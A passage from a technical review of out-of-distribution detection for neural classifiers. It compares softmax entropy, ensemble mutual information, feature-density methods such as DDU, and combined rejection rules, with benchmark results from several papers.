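The four post-hoc scores did worse than MSP on both datasets with all three kinds of network in the study. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the rules. A score that follows input density will not necessarily be low where two known classes overlap.

### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the same ambiguity as aleatoric loss, so more training data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. It is high for an input unlike anything in the training set and falls once the model trains on similar inputs. OOD detection needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that softmax entropy captures aleatoric uncertainty but is not a reliable measure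 of epistemic uncertainty.

The demonstration uses five small networks with a single number as input and two classes. The training data contain both labels near −4 and near 4, so inputs there are ambiguous, and all five networks correctly have high entropy. The region between −2 and 2 is OOD. There the networks' predictions differ, and the entropy of any one network may be high, low or in between. The training loss did not penalize any output in that region, so each network's predictions there are arbitrary.

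That disagreement is itself a usable signal. A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, whose probabilities are averaged at test time. If network $m$ of $M$ outputs $p^{(m)}$ and the average is $\bar p$, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr) + I$$

The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. It measures how much one would learn about the predicted label by finding out which network made the prediction. It is zero when all the networks agree, and it serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Here are three possible inputs for an ensemble of five:

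| Input | Probability of class 1 in each network | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ID | 0.99 in all five | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Ambiguous ID | 0.50 in all five | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| OOD | 0.99, 0.95, 0.50, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.453 |

The entropy of the average cannot separate the ambiguous input from the OOD one, but the mutual information can. The entropy of a single network would work less well than that of the average, because four of the five networks give the OOD input a lower entropy than the ambiguous one.

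Mukhoti and colleagues generalize this. If two inputs have the same ensemble entropy but one has higher mutual information, then by the equation above, that input must have lower average entropy over the individual networks. At least one network must therefore give it lower entropy than the other input, which ranks the two the wrong way round.

The proof is sound, but its result is weaker than the claim in the paper's appendix that softmax entropy "cannot" capture epistemic uncertainty because ensembles can. It guarantees only that at least one network misranks the pair, so the other four could rank it correctly. It also applies only to pairs with similar ensemble entropy. Most ID images in a standard benchmark are clear, and the result does not establish how a network ranks an OOD image against a clear ID image.

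### Tests with ambiguous and clean data

If the argument is right, entropy should fail when the ID data contain many ambiguous inputs. To test this, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which adds digits with several plausible labels to the usual handwritten ones, and used pictures of clothing as the OOD data. Entropy had an AUROC of about 0.84 for all three networks they tried, which were about equally well calibrated. The entropy values for clothing overlapped heavily with those for ambiguous digits.

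They compared softmax entropy with the density of the network's features under a model with one Gaussian per class. This density had an AUROC of 0.71 for a LeNet and 0.89 for a VGG-16, but 0.999 for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization. The last combination is the paper's proposed method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). In a residual network, spectral normalization helps to keep different inputs apart in feature space, so images of clothing are less likely to have features similar to those of digits.

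A second experiment compared feature density and softmax entropy as ways to select images for labelling. Each network started with 20 labelled digits and acquired five more at a time from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels with feature density. It peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy, presumably because this method kept selecting digits that no label could clarify.

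Mukhoti and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. When they increased it from 10% of CIFAR-10 to all of it, an ensemble's average mutual information on test images fell from 0.457 to 0.048 nats. Average softmax entropy fell only from 0.319 to 0.275, and was 0.231 with 20% of the data. This is roughly what we would expect if softmax entropy mainly measured aleatoric uncertainty. But overfitting complicates the comparison, because a network trained on little data has softmax entropy that is too low.

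The gap is much smaller on ordinary benchmarks. The next table gives AUROCs for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. The single network had an ECE of only 0.0085 after temperature scaling.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Entropy of the average, five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
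| Mutual information, five networks | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| Feature density, one network (DDU) | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |

Mutual information beat the ensemble's plain entropy only on Tiny ImageNet. Mukhoti and colleagues expected this. If nearly all ID images are clear, aleatoric uncertainty is low everywhere, so high total entropy is a good sign of epistemic uncertainty.

ImageNet-O is a harsher test because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 classifies confidently and wrongly. A ResNet-50 with an ECE of 0.021 on ImageNet had an entropy AUROC of 0.507, which is about chance. Mutual information from three networks reached 0.555, and feature density reached 0.594. The selection makes this a worst case for entropy, but the result shows that a fairly well calibrated network's entropy can be useless for detecting a particular set of OOD images.

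### Why entropy often works anyway

Pearce and colleagues ask instead why softmax confidence detects out-of-distribution inputs as well as it does. If it contained no epistemic information, its AUROC should be 0.5. In published experiments it is usually between 0.75 and 0.99, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute this performance to a filtering effect in trained networks and to the even arrangement of class directions in the last layer, which they tested by freezing the weights.

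Later layers of a network keep the features that tell the known classes apart and discard most of the rest. An OOD image rarely contains those features in full strength or in their usual combinations. Let $z$ now stand for the vector of last-layer features, and $w_k$ for the direction of class $k$. The logit is then

$$w_k \cdot z = \|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. Weak features make $\|z\|$ small, which has the same effect as a high temperature. An unusual combination lowers the largest cosine. With evenly arranged classes of unit weight, and the same angle to every class but the predicted one, the MSP is

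$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left[-\|z\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta_\text{max}\right)\right]}$$

where $\cos\theta_\text{max}$ is the largest cosine. For a ten-class network, a familiar image with a feature length of 8 and a cosine of 0.9 gets an MSP of 0.997. Halving the length reduces it to 0.864, and lowering the cosine to 0.5 as well brings it down to 0.561. Pearce and colleagues offer the formula as a mental model and admit that it rests on strong assumptions.

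They looked for the filtering effect directly by training a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels and then giving it 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random patterns. The patterns it assigned to each class with the highest confidence were noisy but had recognizable traces of the digit. This supports the idea that confidence responds to learned features, but it is weaker evidence about photographs of unknown objects, which share far more structure with the training images than random pixels do.

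They also answer the concern, which Hein and colleagues' proof supports, that confidence rises far from the data. The easiest way to make an outlier in a two-dimensional plot is to scale up a training point, but an unfamiliar photograph is not a scaled-up version of a familiar one. This answer does not cover an unfamiliar object that has the features of a known class.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pearce and colleagues correctly note that Mukhoti and colleagues focus on data with high aleatoric uncertainty, while their own datasets have little. Mukhoti and colleagues reply in a footnote, also correctly, that feature density beats softmax confidence in Pearce and colleagues' experiments too. Mostly clean data can hide entropy's failure on ambiguous images. If entropy separates OOD images from clear ID images with an AUROC of 0.96, but from ambiguous ID images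 with an AUROC of 0.5, the overall AUROC is 0.914 when a tenth of the ID images are ambiguous and 0.73 when half are.

ImageNet provides a test on real photographs, because many of its images show several objects but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these multi-label images and found that average uncertainty was clearly higher on them than on other ImageNet images. When they tested how well softmax and logit scores separated the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, the AUROC was only around 0.6. High entropy is reasonable for a picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so recalibration should not remove it. This favours Mukhoti and colleagues' account of what entropy measures. Pearce and colleagues' account explains why the average benchmark result is still fairly good.

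### Confident predictions on unknown classes

The opposite failure, low entropy on OOD images, is also common. Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with almost the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. The training task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck. In the example of the two normal classes, the dogs correspond to points on the outer side of one class, where even the true class probabilities do not help detect them.

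Larger networks make the same kind of mistake. Li and colleagues measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models, including ResNets, Vision Transformers and ConvNeXts, on ImageNet-OOD, textures and photographs of plants and animals. The average was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for each of entropy, the largest logit and the energy score. Size and pretraining helped, but the FPR95 of MSP on ImageNet-OOD was still 56.2% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer, compared with 83.2% for a ResNet-18. On the texture class "striped", every score they tried performed close to chance.

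They report similar results for text. BART, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, was 96.3% accurate on ID pairs. Sentence pairs from two other datasets served as OOD data:

| OOD dataset | MSP | Largest logit | Entropy | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (image captions) | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| QNLI (questions about Wikipedia) | 82.6% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 88.3% |

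(The paper's prose puts the QNLI figures above 92%, but its table gives these values.)

These are FPR95 values, and a detector that scored inputs at random would get 95%. On SNLI, the scores did no better than chance. SNLI is a weak test, though, because it uses the same three labels as the training data. Under the label-based rule, its pairs are ID inputs in a different style, so the model should classify them confidently and correctly. QNLI is a better example of a different task, and the scores did slightly better than chance on it.

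None of these experiments used recalibrated models, so a poor temperature could explain some of the failures. Even after recalibration, dogs whose confidence distribution matches that of trucks would remain undetected. That network has only two classes, so no temperature can change how it ranks inputs by entropy.

### What the features retain

If entropy misses relevant information in the features, a better score might recover it. Li and colleagues estimated how much could be recovered by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the last-layer features of ID and OOD images and testing it on held-out images of both kinds. No real detector has such access to the OOD data. Li and colleagues call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 "irreducible error".

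On ImageNet-OOD, the shortfall remained above 0.05 even for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, and it shrank very slowly as models grew. This estimates a limit but doesn't prove one, because a linear oracle can miss a difference that a curved boundary would capture. The true ceiling depends on the total variation distance between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution features. The shortfall is also "irreducible" only for a fixed network, since retraining could produce features that keep more of the difference.

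Li and colleagues studied the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class centre relative to the usual spread of the data. An oracle version that kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given OOD dataset raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. However, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse on textures and on plants and animals. The features contained useful evidence, but nobody could have known which directions to use without seeing the OOD images.

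In other cases, the network's features no longer contain the evidence that an input is out of distribution. A ResNet-18 that learned to separate airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy placed dogs almost exactly where it placed cats in feature space, and the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) describes two ways to resist this problem, known as feature collapse. Some methods, such as DDU, keep distances in feature space tied to distances between inputs. Others train the network to retain extra information, for instance by reconstructing the image.

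In their evaluation, methods of this kind detected OOD inputs well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy as the images became more corrupted. Unlike a forecast of the classifier's errors, an OOD label can be right or wrong regardless of the classifier.

Using one model for both class probabilities and detection has a similar problem. When Mukhoti and colleagues took class probabilities from the Gaussians they had fitted to the features, accuracy hardly changed (95.9%, against 96.0% for the softmax), but the ECE was 0.041 instead of 0.022. They therefore use the softmax for class probabilities and the density for detection, and can apply temperature scaling to the softmax without affecting the density.

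Broad pretraining gives a network more features, but it can also make it unclear which classes are unknown to the network. Among 54 ImageNet classifiers that Li and colleagues compared, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with almost no change in accuracy. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so those models had already trained on the classes that the test treats as unknown.

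### An objection to epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues also doubt that epistemic uncertainty is the right target. They argue that unlimited ID data would determine the model's parameters exactly, so epistemic uncertainty would vanish everywhere. OOD inputs would still exist, so even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty could not be a perfect OOD detector.

They illustrate this with a Bayesian last layer on fixed ResNet-18 features, trained to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. A Bayesian layer keeps a distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. As the training set grew, that distribution narrowed, and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary layer.

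The objection is strong for this setup, because enough ID data completely determine a linear layer's weights and therefore its output for every input. It is weaker for whole networks. No amount of ID data determines a flexible network's output for an X-ray, so two networks can agree on all ID inputs and still disagree about the X-ray. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their ensembles on all of CIFAR-10, and the ensembles' mutual information still detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.972. Whether ensembles keep disagreeing on OOD inputs as datasets grow much larger is an empirical question that the last-layer experiment does not settle. Detection also depends on the networks making different mistakes, because if all five call the dog a truck, their mutual information is as low as for a real truck.

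### Rejecting errors and unknown inputs together

A system that reads medical scans should refer both a doubtful diagnosis and a scan of the wrong organ to a doctor. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) combines the two reasons for rejection in one rule. Let rejecting an ID input cost $c_\text{in}$, accepting an OOD input cost $c_\text{out}$, and misclassifying an accepted ID input cost $1 - c_\text{in} - c_\text{out}$. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common, comparing the expected costs of accepting and rejecting gives the rule to reject when

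$$(1 - c_\text{in} - c_\text{out})\bigl(1 - \max_k q_k(x)\bigr) + c_\text{out}\,\frac{f_\text{out}(x)}{f_\text{in}(x)} > c_\text{in}$$

The paper also constructs cases in which Chow's rule, applied to ID class probabilities alone, accepts every input that the optimal rule rejects, and cases in which it does the reverse.

With $c_\text{in}$ and $c_\text{out}$ both 0.2, the combined rule for the two normal classes rejects the input 0.45. The true chance of error at this input is 0.142 and the density ratio is 1.12, so the error term is 0.6 × 0.142 = 0.085 and the OOD term is 0.2 / 1.12 = 0.179. Neither term exceeds 0.2, but their sum, 0.264, does.

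This rule needs calibrated probabilities because it adds a probability of error to another quantity, so the size of that probability matters. A detector that only ranks inputs can tolerate any distortion that preserves their order. If an overconfident network output 0.99 instead of 0.858 for the same input, the error term would shrink to 0.006, the sum would be 0.185, and the system would accept the input. Entropy cannot simply replace $1 - \max_k q_k$, because an entropy in nats is not an error rate.

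The density ratio must also be scaled correctly. Doubling it by mistake would lower the OOD term to 0.089 and the sum to 0.175, again reversing the decision. A low ECE is not quite enough either, because the rule requires the chance of error among inputs with both the same confidence and the same density ratio. ID inputs in sparse regions may well have a higher error rate than their confidence suggests.

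*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler system, which accepts an input only if its OOD score and its classification confidence pass separate thresholds. The two scores don't need a common scale, so calibration makes no difference once both thresholds have been reset. However, the system can't reject an input on the combined strength of two moderate warnings. With thresholds that match the two terms above, it would accept the input 0.45.

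They count an accepted OOD input as an error, just like an accepted misclassification. One of their measures is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over the range of ID acceptance rates. The table shows this average for a DeiT-B transformer on ImageNet, with MSP as the confidence score.

| Second score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None (MSP only) | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) | 22.9% | 7.9% |
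| Mahalanobis distance | 22.6% | 7.7% |

Using two thresholds cannot score worse than using one, because the measure takes the best pair on the test data and one of the two can always be set so low that it rejects nothing, so only the size of the gain is informative. The Mahalanobis distance cut the average error by about a fifth on far-OOD images but by only 6% on near-OOD ones.

A fairer experiment set the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and then tested with handwritten digits as the OOD data. It measured the F1 score, which balances the share of accepted inputs that are correctly classified ID images against the share of all ID images that are accepted and correctly classified.

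| Scores | Thresholds from validation data | Best thresholds for the test data |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The second score still improved on ReAct alone by 1.1 points, but choosing thresholds on the wrong kind of OOD data made the two-score system 5.9 points worse.

Li, Sha and colleagues also tested two versions of the combined cost-based rule, each using a simple feature statistic in place of the unknown density ratio. On CIFAR-100, the better version lowered the average error from 20.3% to 19.9% on near-OOD data and from 36.8% to 35.7% on far-OOD data. On ImageNet, both versions were slightly worse than MSP alone. The optimal rule is of limited use without a good estimate of the density ratio, however accurate the class probabilities are.

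Better classifier training helped more on near-OOD data than adding any second score. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the best second score raised the near-OOD F1 score from 67.4 to 67.7. SURE+, a training recipe that combines stronger image augmentation, a search for flat minima and weight averaging, raised it to 70.7 with MSP alone. Part of that gain comes directly from the rise in accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, because each additional correct prediction is one more that the system can accept.
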